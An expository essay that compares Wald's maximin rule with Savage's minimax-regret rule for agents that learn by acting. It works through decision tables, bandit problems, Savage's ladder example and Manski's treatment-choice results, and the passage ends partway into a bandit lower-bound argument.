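# Minimax Regret and Maximin Value as Criteria for Agents That Must Explore

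## Two rules for choosing without probabilities

Maximin and minimax regret are rules from decision theory for an agent that must choose without knowing how the world will respond or having probabilities for the possible responses. Under maximin, the agent takes the option whose worst possible result is best. An agent using minimax regret considers how far each option could fall short of the best one available, and takes the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The statistician Abraham Wald established maximin in statistics between 1939 and 1950, and fellow statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951.

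The two rules lead to the same choice on many problems, but they can lead to very different choices for agents that learn by acting, such as a doctor with an untried drug or a program that picks which advertisement to show. Such an agent can learn what an option is worth only by trying it, so a rule that steers it away from uncertain options also prevents it from learning their value.

Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risk, where people know the odds. In *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, a tutorial on the first rule, Sniedovich describes the agent under this uncertainty as having a list of possible states of the world, knowing that exactly one of them is the true one, and having no reason to think any state more likely than another. This differs from thinking the states equally likely, because an agent that gave every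 state the same probability would have probabilities, and could take the option with the highest average reward.

### Environments and policies

A decision table sets out such a problem with one row for each option, one column for each state, and a reward in each cell. It can also represent an agent that acts many times and changes course as it learns. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, gives the example of poker. Before the first card is dealt, a player could in principle write in a notebook what to do in every situation that might arise. The whole game then becomes a single choice among a finite number of possible notebooks.

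A notebook of this kind is a policy, a complete plan for what the agent does after every possible history. The rows of the table are policies and the columns are environments. An environment is a full description of how the world responds to the agent's actions.

A policy also specifies which experiments to run. In *Basic Ideas of a General Theory of Statistical Decision Rules*, Wald (1952) defined a decision rule as a plan that prescribes, after every observation, whether to stop with a final decision or make another observation. Maximin and minimax regret therefore need no separate rule for exploration. A criterion leads an agent to explore if the policy it selects includes trials.

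Write $V(\pi,e)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $e$. The maximin value is the highest expected reward that a policy can guarantee across all the environments the agent considers possible, and Wald's criterion selects a policy that attains it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{e}\ V(\pi,e)$$

Regret is the reward of the best comparison policy minus the reward the agent obtained, in the same environment:

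$$R(\pi,e)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',e)-V(\pi,e)$$

The policy, or class of policies, on the left of the minus sign is the comparator. Here it is whatever someone who knew $e$ from the start would do. Savage's criterion, minimax regret, selects a policy that attains

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{e}\ R(\pi,e)$$

### A table on which they disagree

Suppose an agent has a safe option worth 4 whatever happens, and a risky one worth 3 in a bad state and 10 in a good one.

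| Option | Reward, bad state | Reward, good state | Lowest reward | Regret, bad state | Regret, good state | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Risky | 3 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Maximin selects the safe option because its lowest reward is 4, compared with 3 for the risky option. Minimax regret selects the risky option because it falls at most 1 short of the best available reward (3 instead of 4 in the bad state), while the safe option can fall 6 short (4 instead of 10 in the good state).

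If the risky option paid 1,000 instead of 10 in the good state, an agent using maximin would still take the safe option, because maximin compares only the worst payoffs. Minimax regret compares the 6 the agent might miss by playing safe with the 1 it might lose by taking the risk, so the agent takes the risk to avoid the larger regret. Minimax regret does not always favor the risky option. If that option paid 0 or 5, the agent might miss 1 by playing safe or lose 4 by taking the risk, and both rules would lead it to play safe.

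The two rules also respond differently to a bonus of 7 that the agent receives in the bad state whatever it does. The safe option now yields 11 in the bad state and 4 in the good one, while the risky option yields 10 in both, so the maximin choice switches to the risky option. The regrets don't change, because the bonus raises the agent's reward and the comparator's by the same amount. A bonus that the agent cannot influence can therefore change its choice under maximin but not under minimax regret.

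### Randomising, and the game against nature

Under either rule, an agent may do best by choosing at random. Suppose the agent in the table takes the risky option with probability $p$. Its expected regret is $p$ in the bad state and $6(1-p)$ in the good one. Raising $p$ increases the first and decreases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $p=6/7$. The worst expected regret is then 6/7, slightly below the 1 that results from always taking the risky option. For maximin, the lowest expected reward is $4-p$, which is highest at $p=0$, so randomizing does not help here.

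Savage gives a simpler case, an even-money bet on an event about which the agent knows nothing. Taking the bet brings a regret of 1 if the event does not happen, and declining brings a regret of 1 if it does. Deciding by a fair coin flip cuts the largest expected regret to one half, because it spreads the regret across both outcomes instead of concentrating it in one.

Maximin can also call for mixing when no single option pays the most in every state. In a table from Sniedovich, one option pays 2 in the first state and 3 in the second, and the other pays 4 and 1. If the agent must pick one option outright, the first is best because it guarantees 2. If the agent instead picks the first with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4, its expected payoff is 2.5 in either state. But Sniedovich describes the problem as a game in which nature, the imagined opponent that picks the environment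 worst for the agent, moves after seeing the agent's choice, and in that game the guarantee stays at 2. Mixing raises it to an expected 2.5 only if nature must pick the environment before the agent's option is drawn.

An agent with probabilities never has this reason to randomise. As Savage points out, the expected reward of a mixture is a weighted mean of the expected rewards of the options in it, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

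The mathematics of mixing comes from John von Neumann's theory of zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent's payoff is $V(\pi,e)$ in the maximin game and $-R(\pi,e)$ in the regret game, and nature's payoff is the negative of the agent's. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite zero-sum game where both players may mix, the highest average payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the other can limit it. Nature's mixture over environments is formally a probability distribution, which a Bayesian would call a prior. Wald called this distribution least favourable when it makes the agent's best average result as poor as possible. He reported that, where a least favourable distribution exists, a minimax policy is also the best reply to it under fairly general conditions.

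On the 4/3/10 table, nature's best strategy differs between the two games. In the maximin game, nature can make the bad state certain, and the agent gets 4. In the regret game, doing so would produce no regret, because an agent sure of the bad state takes the safe option, which is the best choice there. Nature does best by giving the bad state probability 6/7, where both options have an expected reward of 4 and the agent would gain the most from knowing the true state. Low rewards therefore help nature in a regret game only if they increase how much the agent loses by not knowing the state.

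Neither Wald nor Savage thought the world was really hostile. In his 1950 book, quoted in *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), Wald conceded that nature can hardly wish to maximise the statistician's risk and suggested only that it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. Savage objected even to picturing nature as an opponent, which he blamed for the belief that the minimax rule is ultra-pessimistic. That belief fits the maximin game far better than the regret game.

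### From single states to credal sets

Agents usually know more than the table shows. For example, an agent may know only that the chance of the good state lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 2. A credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions, represents this kind of partial knowledge. "Convex" means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so that a worst member exists.

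Maximin carries over by replacing the worst environment with the worst distribution. For a credal set $C$ the agent maximises its lowest expected reward, a rule that economists call maxmin expected utility:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_{e\sim\mu}\,V(\pi,e)$$

If the good state has probability $g$, the risky option is worth $3+7g$ on average, which exceeds the safe option's 4 when $g$ is above 1/7. A maximin agent that knows only that $g$ lies between 1/10 and 1/2 evaluates the risky option at $g = 1/10$, gets 3.7, and chooses the safe option. If the lower limit were 1/5, the value would be 4.4 and the agent would choose the risky option. If $C$ contains every distribution over the states, the worst one puts all its weight on a single state, and the rule reduces to the original one.

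Regret needs one more decision, about what the comparator knows. It might know the true state, in which case the agent's regret under a distribution is the average of its regrets in the separate states. Or it might know only the distribution:

$$R(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\mu}V(\pi',e)-\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\mu}V(\pi,e)$$

Savage worked out both. The second figure, regret against a comparator that knows only the odds, is never larger than the first, regret against one that knows the state, because knowing the odds does not let the comparator fit its choice to each draw. When every distribution is possible, the two give the same largest regret, but with a narrower credal set they can differ. Suppose $g$ lies between 1/10 and 1/2. An agent that measures itself against someone who knows the state should take the risky option with probability 6/7, as before, and its largest regret is about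 0.86. Measured against someone who knows only $g$, it should take the risky option with probability 25/28, and its largest regret is about 0.27. Most of the 0.86 is a shortfall that no policy could have avoided, so the second comparator seems the better test of a learner, which can hope to learn the odds but not to foresee each draw.

### What Wald and Savage meant by loss

Wald wrote about minimising the maximum risk, or expected loss, rather than maximising the minimum reward. He came to the idea through hypothesis testing. Giocoli traces it to a 1939 paper in which Wald treated a statistical test as a choice of action and weighed errors by the losses they caused. The idea found a wartime application in 1943, when a US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, complained that statisticians' tests of ordnance used far too many shells, since a seasoned officer could see after a few hundred rounds which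 method of firing was better. Wald responded with a sequential test, which decides after each observation whether to continue. By 1945 he was describing statistical problems as games against nature. Wald (1949) proved in *Statistical Decision Functions* that minimax solutions exist under weak conditions, and he published a book with the same title in 1950.

Savage had by then written a long review of the book, published in 1951. In it he defined the loss of an act in a given state as the most that any act could earn in that state minus what this act earns, which is the regret defined above. In his 1954 book he kept the word "loss" and rejected "regret", which some had proposed, because he thought it was too emotionally charged and likely to suggest that the agent always finds out what it missed. The terms in the older literature can therefore be confusing. Savage's "minimax rule" is now called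 minimax regret, and Wald's "minimax" becomes maximin when one counts rewards instead of losses.

The two rules differ in what they mean by "loss". If loss means negative income, a reward of 4 is a loss of −4, so minimising the largest loss is the same as maximising the smallest reward, which favours the safe option. If loss means regret, minimising the largest loss favours the risky option.

Wald could leave the matter open because the readings coincide in his usual problems. In the 1950 address he set the loss at zero whenever the statistician makes the right decision, and added the cost of the observations. Someone who already knew the truth would decide correctly without observing anything, and so would have a risk of zero. The best attainable result is therefore zero in every column, and the shortfall from the best equals the loss. More generally, the rules can differ only when the best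 attainable reward varies between environments, as in a table whose columns have best rewards of 4 and 10.

According to Savage, Wald always stated the minimax rule in terms of negative income. In conversation, Wald called the regret version Savage's invention and was tentatively sympathetic to it. Savage thought the negative-income version was untenable for statistics because it can lead an agent to ignore all data, however relevant.

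Savage thought minimax regret had limits too. Under that rule, someone in 1954 who was offered an even-money bet that the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970 should toss a coin, though almost anyone would have bet against it. Both rules can lead to worse choices because they ignore what the agent knows about the odds. By the 1972 edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics. Even in 1954 he had offered only a limited defence, that an agent unsure of its own probabilities may reasonably settle for the guarantee if the largest possible regret is small. He thought it often is small, because observations are often easy to obtain.

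A puzzle in the same book shows how observation lowers minimax regret. Of three numbered coins, either two are pennies and one is a dime, or the reverse, and the player must name the denomination of the odd one out. The penalty for a wrong answer is 8, and the fee for looking at one coin is 1. Without looking, the player's best option is to guess at random, with an expected regret of 4. Looking at a coin fixed in advance raises the guaranteed figure to 5, because that coin might be the odd one, so seeing it doesn't improve the guess in the worst case. But a player who inspects a coin at random and names the opposite denomination is wrong only one time in three, for an expected regret of 1 + 8/3, or about 3.67. Under minimax regret, the player should therefore look at a random coin, and this holds for any fee below 4/3.

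### Bandits and the exploration problem

In the coin puzzle, looking and guessing are separate acts, but in a bandit every choice both earns a reward and yields information. A bandit is a repeated choice among options, called arms after the lever of a slot machine, in which the agent sees only the result of the arm it chose. The number of rounds is the horizon, $T$. The arm that is best on present knowledge may not be the arm most worth learning about, and the exploration problem is how often to choose the second over the first. In most bandits the rewards also vary from pull to pull, so a single trial reveals little. In the simplest case, which has no such noise, the agent plays the 4/3/10 table for $T$ rounds, and the state is unknown but fixed throughout. If the agent never tries the risky arm, its regret may be as high as $6T$. If it tries the arm once and then keeps to the better of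 the two, its regret is at most 1 for any horizon, but it can no longer guarantee itself 4 in every round.

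## When maximin refuses to explore or pay for information

Under maximin, a trial can be unacceptable even if it lowers the agent's guaranteed total reward only slightly. Suppose an agent has 100 rounds and two arms. The known arm gives a reward of 0.5 every time. The unknown arm gives either 0.9 every time or 0.1 every time, and the agent has no probabilities for the two cases. One pull reveals which case holds, so an agent that intends to try the unknown arm should do so in the first round and then stick with the better arm. A later trial loses just as much reward if the arm is bad and gains less if it is good.

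| Policy | Total if the arm pays 0.1 | Total if the arm pays 0.9 | Guaranteed total | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never try | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Try once | 49.6 | 90 | 49.6 | 0.4 |

An agent using maximin never tries the arm, because 50 is more than 49.6. It gives up a possible gain of 40 to avoid a possible loss of 0.4. An agent using minimax regret almost always tries it. If the agent tries the arm with probability $q$, its expected regret is $0.4q$ when the arm is bad and $40(1-q)$ when the arm is good. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at $q=100/101$, or about 0.99, where both are just under 0.4.

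A longer horizon doesn't change the maximin choice. Over $T$ rounds, the trial can lose at most 0.4, while the possible gain is $0.4T$. With a million rounds, the agent would give up a possible gain of 400,000 to avoid a possible loss of 0.4.

Even a little knowledge of the odds can make a maximin agent explore, though. If the arm is good with probability $g$, a trial increases the expected total reward when $0.4Tg$ exceeds $0.4(1-g)$, that is, when $g$ is above $1/(T+1)$. With 100 rounds the threshold is 1 in 101, so a maximin agent will try the arm if every value of $g$ in its credal set is at least 2 per cent. The agent in the table doesn't try it because it cannot rule out that $g$ is zero.

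### The general condition

The same thing happens in any problem where the safe arm might turn out to be the best one. Let $\sigma$ be the policy of always playing the safe arm, and suppose it earns the same total $v$ in every environment. Suppose also that in one possible environment, $e_0$, no policy earns more than $v$. Then for any policy $\pi$,

$$\min_e V(\pi,e)\ \le\ V(\pi,e_0)\ \le\ V(\sigma,e_0)\ =\ v\ =\ \min_e V(\sigma,e)$$

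The first step holds because a policy's worst result cannot be better than its result in $e_0$. The second holds because the safe arm is optimal in $e_0$. The last two steps hold because the safe arm always gives the same reward. No policy can guarantee more than $v$, so playing the safe arm forever is a maximin policy.

The argument holds for any policy $\pi$, including a randomised one, so randomising over whether to explore doesn't help. It also covers credal sets, with a distribution in place of $e_0$. The argument doesn't depend on the other environments, so the safe policy would remain maximin even if we added a thousand in which the unknown arm gives a very large reward, as long as $e_0$ stayed in the set.

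If pulling the unknown arm in $e_0$ lowers the agent's total reward, the agent must never pull it. Until its first trial, the agent sees only the safe arm's rewards, which are the same in every environment, so it cannot choose to explore in the good environments but not in $e_0$. Any policy that might try the unknown arm is just as likely to try it in $e_0$, where doing so brings its total below $v$. The agent therefore freezes, staying on the safe arm for the whole horizon and never learning whether that was the right choice.

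When the safe arm's reward varies, the proof holds only if $e_0$ is the environment where that reward is lowest. The bonus of 7 in the earlier table violated this condition because the safe option's lowest reward was then in the good state, where that option was not the best.

### When trials raise the guarantee

Maximin does lead to exploration when the agent knows that one of the unknown arms is better than the safe arm but doesn't know which. For example, the known arm might still yield 0.5 per round, while one of two unknown arms yields 0.9 and the other 0.1. Over 100 rounds, an agent that explores gets 90 if it tries the better arm first. If it tries the worse arm first, it switches after one round and gets $0.1+99\times0.9=89.2$. Exploring therefore guarantees 89.2, or an expected 89.6 if the agent chooses its first arm by a fair coin flip, while the known arm guarantees only 50.

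The proof above does not apply here, because the known arm is not the best choice in either environment. The two rules also agree in this special case, since the best attainable total is 90 in both environments and regret is therefore 90 minus the reward. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse the two criteria, although they yield the same choice only in special cases.

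This result is fragile. Suppose the agent cannot rule out a third environment in which both unknown arms pay 0.1. The known arm is optimal there, so the maximin agent goes back to it and accepts 50. To explore, a maximin agent must know that a search will succeed, not just that it might.

### Freezing and indifference

In many bandits, maximin does not select freezing or any other particular policy. Suppose each arm pays 1 with an unknown probability anywhere from 0 to 1, and otherwise pays nothing. In one possible environment no arm ever pays, so every policy earns zero there. No policy can earn less than zero in any environment, so all policies have the same guarantee and all of them are maximin. An agent could see one arm pay in 50 pulls out of 50 and another in none out of 50, then pull the second arm forever, and still satisfy the rule. Good results so far cannot raise the guarantee,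 because the guarantee is what a policy earns in the worst environment, where those results never occur.

If we add a known arm that gives a reward of 0.01 every round, the maximin agent is no longer indifferent. It must play that arm forever, because the other arms might give no reward.

The essay *Subagent perfect minimax* illustrates the indifference problem with a two-step example. The agent first receives a dollar with unknown probability $p$, then chooses between an action worth a dollar and an action worth nothing. The sensible policy always takes the second dollar, but its worst case is $p=0$, where it earns only that dollar. A policy that throws the second dollar away whenever the first one arrived also guarantees one dollar in expectation, so maximin ranks the two equally. If $p$ is at least some small positive $\epsilon$, the sensible policy guarantees $1+\epsilon$ and is the only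 maximin policy. The essay therefore looks for a stability condition to remove such ties.

Raising the floor in this way would not lead maximin to prefer exploration in the bandit problem. If every arm gives a reward with probability at least $\epsilon$, there is still an environment in which every arm does so with probability exactly $\epsilon$, and all policies do equally well there too. Savage's principle of admissibility, which discards a policy if another does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, does not help much either. It still allows always playing the first arm, because any policy that leaves that arm does worse in an environment where only that arm ever gives a reward.

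Minimax regret avoids the tie because an environment in which all arms are equally bad produces no regret. The largest regret arises in environments where the arms differ, so the agent's choices affect it. When the arms are noisy, a single trial no longer reveals an arm's value, and no strategy can reduce the largest regret below a certain bound, but the agent still has a reason to explore.

### The ladder and the coin

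Freezing can occur even over a short horizon, when an agent makes one decision and may run a test first. In Savage's 1954 example, a person about to climb a ladder wonders whether it is defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 in either case. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury worth −10 if it is not.

| Act | Defective | Sound | Regret if defective | Regret if sound |
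|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a new ladder | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Use the old one | −10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Under maximin the person buys a new ladder, which gives −1 in either state. Suppose someone then offers a free test of the old ladder that gives the right answer 99 times in 100, whichever state the ladder is in. A person who follows the test gets an expected 0.98 if the ladder is sound and −1.09 if it is defective. Since −1.09 is below −1, maximin still requires the person to throw the old ladder away and buy a new one, whatever the test shows. Savage called this absurd on the face of it. It follows from the condition proved above, because buying costs the same in both states and is the best act in one of them.

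The only exception is a test that never passes a defective ladder. Following it yields −1 or 1, so it guarantees the same value as buying, and the principle of admissibility favours the test. But the person would still not pay a penny for it.

The test is valuable under minimax regret. Without it, the person minimizes the largest expected regret by using the old ladder with probability 2/11, which leaves that regret at about 1.64. Following the 99 per cent test lowers it to 0.09, so the person would pay 1.5 for the test.

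Savage took a second example from the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann. A person sees $n$ tosses of a coin whose probability of heads, $p$, is unknown, and must then name a number $\hat p$ as a forecast for the next toss. The fine is $(1-\hat p)^2$ if it lands heads and $\hat p^2$ if it lands tails, so the expected income is

$$-(\hat p-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

Forecasting one half gives a loss of exactly 1/4 for every value of $p$, and no other forecast does better if the coin is fair. This makes it another safe arm, and someone using maximin would still choose it after a thousand heads in a row.

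The second term, $p(1-p)$, is the fine that even a person who knew $p$ would expect to pay. Regret excludes it, leaving only $(\hat p-p)^2$. The forecast that minimises the largest regret uses the tosses, and its regret is $1/[4(1+\sqrt n)^2]$ for every $p$. After 100 tosses this is about 0.002, whereas the regret from ignoring the tosses can reach 0.25.

Savage saw a fault in the regret answer too. It pulls the forecast towards one half, which helps if the coin is nearly fair and hurts otherwise. With 100 tosses, forecasting the observed share of heads does better unless $p$ lies between about 0.29 and 0.71. Savage thought most people would prefer the observed share, at least with large samples, and he considered this a valid objection to treating minimax as more than a rule of thumb. This fault is still much smaller than ignoring the tosses.

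### Tests with no value under minimax regret

Savage thought that only the income version of the rule could lead an agent to ignore extensive evidence. Parmigiani (1992) disputed this in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, giving an example in which an agent ignores evidence under minimax regret but not under maximin. He also proved that for every payoff table with two final acts and at least three states, whether it lists incomes or regrets, there is an experiment that a minimax agent will ignore.

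A small table shows how this can happen.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 0 |

A test reveals whether state 3 holds but does not distinguish state 1 from state 2. Before the test, a maximin agent's choice depends on states 2 and 3, where it might get nothing. Choosing A or B by a fair coin guarantees an expected 0.5. After the test, it can choose A in state 3 and B otherwise, which guarantees 1, so it would pay up to 0.5 for the result.

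A minimax-regret agent would pay nothing for the test. In every state, the wrong act earns 1 less than the right one, so flipping a coin between them keeps the largest expected regret at 0.5. If the test rules out state 3, the agent still doesn't know whether A or B is right, and its largest expected regret stays at 0.5. The large rewards in state 1 make that state irrelevant to the maximin agent, but they cancel out when regret is calculated. In Savage's three-coin puzzle, looking at a coin chosen in advance is worthless in the same way.

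Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, answered that minimax regret survives this criticism better than it first appears. In some problems, no experiment has value under maximin, but in every problem there is a possible experiment that a minimax-regret agent would pay for. If an experiment reveals the true state, for example, the agent can choose the best act and have no regret. Perfect information is therefore worth the whole of the largest regret the agent faced before, which is 1.64 in the ladder problem. The same information is worth nothing to a maximin agent, because a defective ladder still means a loss of 1.

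Sadler also pointed out that a Bayesian would never pay for some relevant experiments. In the three-state table, a Bayesian who thinks state 1 at least as likely as state 2 will choose A whatever the test shows, and so has no use for it. One who gives the states probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 would pay up to 0.3. Refusing to pay for one relevant test is therefore weak evidence against a decision rule. Parmigiani's result shows that minimax regret does not guarantee that an agent will value every relevant observation, but the ladder is worse because no observation could be worth buying for the agent in it.

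### When ignoring an observation is reasonable

Sometimes an agent does well to ignore what it observes. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern describe a doctor who learns a patient's address before deciding whether the patient has flu or tuberculosis. The doctor knows how common each disease is overall, but not how the rates might vary by neighbourhood. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if every relation between address and disease is possible, ignoring the address and choosing the best treatment for the overall rates is optimal in the worst case.

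Using the address can make things worse. Suppose one patient in three has tuberculosis. Always diagnosing flu is wrong a third of the time. If the doctor conditions each possible distribution on the address, the probability of tuberculosis could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever address it is. This widening of uncertainty after an observation is called dilation. A doctor who then guards against the worst of these probabilities tosses a coin and is wrong half the time. *When Ignorance is Bliss* distinguishes between an agent that applies the worst-case rule afresh after each observation and one that chooses a whole policy in advance, and notes that the first would pay not to receive information. Here, a doctor of the first kind would pay up to a sixth of the cost of a wrong diagnosis to avoid learning the address.

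A Bayesian never has this problem. Grünwald and Halpern recall I. J. Good's proof that an agent with a prior should, by its own expectations, always use free information. A similar guarantee sometimes holds for worst-case agents. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) studies a class of problems in which data can resolve only part of the uncertainty. It proves that for an agent applying the worst-case rule after each observation, a more informative experiment is never worth less than a less informative one. One experiment is more informative than another if adding noise to its results would reproduce the other's. Such an agent would therefore never pay to stay ignorant, but it could still face the ladder problem, in which every experiment is worth nothing.

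The doctor's policy looks reasonable for one patient with no records to consult, but much less so for a doctor who sees thousands of patients and eventually learns each one's true diagnosis. Always diagnosing flu has the same expected error rate however address and disease are related, and it is the best policy if they are unrelated, so the freezing condition holds again. A maximin doctor would go on ignoring addresses even after years in which every case of tuberculosis came from the same street, whereas a minimax-regret doctor would have to use the records, because the regret from ignoring them could grow with every patient.

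### Choosing a treatment after a trial

The economist Charles Manski considered how a health authority should use trial data on a new treatment when it already knows how well the standard one works. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), he explains that the maximin choice ignores the trial data, whatever they show. The new treatment might be worse, so the authority keeps the standard one.

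Suppose the standard treatment cures half of all patients, and a new one cures all 100 patients in a trial. A policy of switching only after such a result goes wrong if the new treatment actually cures slightly fewer than half of patients and cured all 100 by chance. This possibility lowers the guaranteed cure rate by about $10^{-33}$, which is enough to rule the policy out under maximin.

Even a tiny trial is useful under minimax regret. With two treatments, Manski notes, the regret of a decision rule is the probability that it picks the worse treatment multiplied by how much worse that treatment is. With no data, the authority in this example should toss a coin, and its largest regret is 0.25. Suppose instead that it tests the new treatment on one patient and adopts it only if that patient recovers. If the true cure rate $q$ is above one half, the authority makes a mistake with probability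 $1-q$, and the mistake lowers the cure rate by $q-\tfrac12$. The product is largest at $q=\tfrac34$, where it is 0.0625, and cure rates below one half give the same maximum by symmetry. Testing one patient therefore cuts the largest regret to a quarter of its value without data. Maximin requires the authority to keep the standard treatment whatever the trial shows, and the largest regret of that rule is 0.5.

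The usual statistical practice lies between the two. A conventional test approves the new treatment only if the data would be surprising were it no better than the old one, which limits the chance of a wrong approval to, say, 5 per cent. The test does not account for how much harm a mistake would do, and it allows a far higher chance of wrongly keeping the old treatment. Manski and the economist Aleksey Tetenov compared common tests with the simple rule of choosing whichever treatment did better in the trial. Manski reports that the simple rule always came much closer to the best attainable result across a wide range of sample sizes and designs.

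Some uncertainty remains no matter how large the trial is, for example when patients drop out and their outcomes are unknown. D'Adamo (2023), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity*, recalls Manski's finding that if the data leave open whether a treatment helps or harms, a planner using minimax regret treats a randomly chosen fraction of the population. Suppose the new treatment might raise the cure rate by as much as 30 percentage points or lower it by as much as 10. Treating three quarters of patients limits the largest regret to 7.5 points. A maximin planner would treat no one. Dividing the population also produces evidence on both treatments, though the calculation does not include this benefit.

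More data can still harm a planner who minimises regret but ignores sampling error. Manski examined a two-step method in which a planner estimates from a sample which states are possible, then minimises the largest regret as if that estimate were exact. In this problem, the data show each person's outcome under only one of two treatments, and the planner must give everyone the same treatment. The method's largest regret rose from about 0.34 with a sample of 25 people to 0.40 with 100. This is partly because sampling error makes the choice more random in the smaller sample, which spreads regret across the states. A planner who considers regret only after seeing the data may lose the guarantee, which applies to policies chosen with the sampling in mind.

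If neither treatment is familiar, maximin usually ranks all treatment policies equally. In *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, Guggenberger and Huang (2025) observe that often every policy is maximin, as when both treatments might cure nobody and every policy therefore has the same worst case. They compute minimax-regret rules instead. Exact formulas for these rules are rare, though Jörg Stoye found some in 2009, including one for testing a new treatment against a known one. For problems without a formula, Guggenberger and Huang have a computer play the game against nature repeatedly, with each side choosing its best reply to the average of the other's past play.

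Guggenberger and Huang checked the method on two treatments with 300 patients each, where Stoye's result puts the smallest possible largest regret at 0.00694. Symmetry reduced the number of deterministic policies to consider, but about $10^{13{,}637}$ remained. The program took 51 minutes to find a mixture of these policies that matched Stoye's figure. They then applied the method to several new treatments competing with a known one, a problem for which no formula exists. Maximin is much easier to compute here, but only because its answer does not depend on the data.

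### When to pay for another study

A planner can also use the first study to decide whether to buy a second. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) considers a planner who has an estimate of a policy's effect and a standard error, which measures the estimate's typical sampling error. The planner can adopt the policy, reject it, or pay a fixed cost for a second study and then decide. A wrong final decision causes regret equal to the size of the effect, and buying the second study adds its cost to the planner's regret.

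If the planner looked only at worst-case welfare, they would never approve the policy, because it might be very harmful, and so they would have no reason to commission research on it. Under minimax regret, the planner's decision depends on the estimate divided by its standard error. The planner adopts the policy if this ratio is above some threshold, rejects it if the ratio is below the negative of that threshold, and pays for a second study if the ratio is in between. This middle range is wider when the second study is cheaper.

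The minimax-regret threshold does not depend on the largest effect considered possible, as long as that limit is not too small. A larger effect makes a mistake worse but also less likely, because the data will probably reveal the effect. Moderate effects therefore cause the most regret, because they matter but the data can easily miss them. For a maximin planner, by contrast, raising the largest possible harm always makes approval look worse.

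From the threshold, Epanomeritakis and Viviano derive the cost at which the planner stops wanting a second study, which they call the A-value. It is higher when the first study was inconclusive or imprecise, because an imprecise study could have missed larger effects. The usual standard of statistical significance requires an estimate of at least 1.96 standard errors. By their calculations, a planner should insist on that much evidence before deciding only if an equally precise second study costs about 0.15 per cent of the standard error, with both measured in units of welfare. If it costs more, the planner should settle for weaker evidence.

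When the method was applied to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout for each, the median A-value was about $3,500. The mean was $310,000, because a few programmes combined large stakes with poor evidence. With a follow-up cost of $500,000, only three of the 42 merited another study. Minimax regret therefore justifies research where a mistake would be expensive and the present evidence could easily be wrong, rather than in every case. The model leaves out what people lose while they wait for the second study, a loss that would depend on the unknown effect, so it suits decisions in which the delay is short compared with the life of the policy.

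### Data of unknown quality

Agents may also be unsure how much to trust their data. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, study an agent that wants to know which of two states holds and receives signals from a source of unknown accuracy. The source might be right every time, or no more often than a coin flip. Under maximin, nature picks the useless source and the agent ignores the signals. The problem has the same structure as the coin forecast, with a belief of one half as the safe arm.

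Che and colleagues apply minimax regret by comparing the agent's belief with that of an observer who knows the source's accuracy. Suppose both start with even odds and one signal arrives in favour of the first state. The observer becomes certain of that state if the source is perfect and stays at 1/2 if it is useless. Regret is the squared difference between the agent's belief and the observer's, so the agent minimizes its maximum regret by moving to 3/4, which is equally far from 1/2 and 1.

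The agent's largest regret never falls to zero, however many signals it plans to collect. For each sample size $n$, nature can choose a source that is accurate enough to matter but too weak to settle the agent's doubt, with an advantage over a coin that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. But real sources do not usually get worse because someone takes a larger sample. If the accuracy is fixed and even slightly better than chance, the agent eventually learns the truth.

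The agent learns slowly because it always allows for the possibility that the source is weaker than it looks. In large samples it draws weaker conclusions than the evidence supports. Its error shrinks roughly like $e^{-C\sqrt n}$ for some constant $C$, while the error of the observer who knows the source's accuracy shrinks exponentially in $n$. Four times as much data doubles the exponent for the agent and quadruples it for the observer, while a maximin agent with the same data would still be at one half.

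## Why low worst-case regret requires exploration, and how EXP3 supplies it

When rewards are noisy, one pull is not enough to tell which arm is better, so a policy with low regret in every environment must give up some reward to try arms many times. Suppose the agent knows that arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.6 in the other. Over 10,000 rounds, an agent that never tries B has no regret in the first environment and a regret of 1,000 in the second. Never trying B is also the maximin policy, because A has the same average reward in both environments and is the better arm in the first.

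### Two bandits that look alike

An agent that tries B only a few times does not do much better. Pulls of A look the same in both environments, so the agent can learn which one it is in only by pulling B. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how well data separate two hypotheses, grows here by about 0.081 with each pull of B. If the agent pulls B $n$ times on average in the first environment, Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of any event, such as the agent choosing B in round 500, differs between the two environments by at most $\sqrt{0.081n/2}$, or about $0.2\sqrt n$.

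If $n$ is 4, the probabilities differ by at most 0.4, so the agent chooses B in at most about 4,000 more rounds in the second environment than in the first. It spends at least about 6,000 rounds of the second environment on the worse arm, for a regret of at least about 600. In the first environment, the four trials of B add only 0.4 to its regret.

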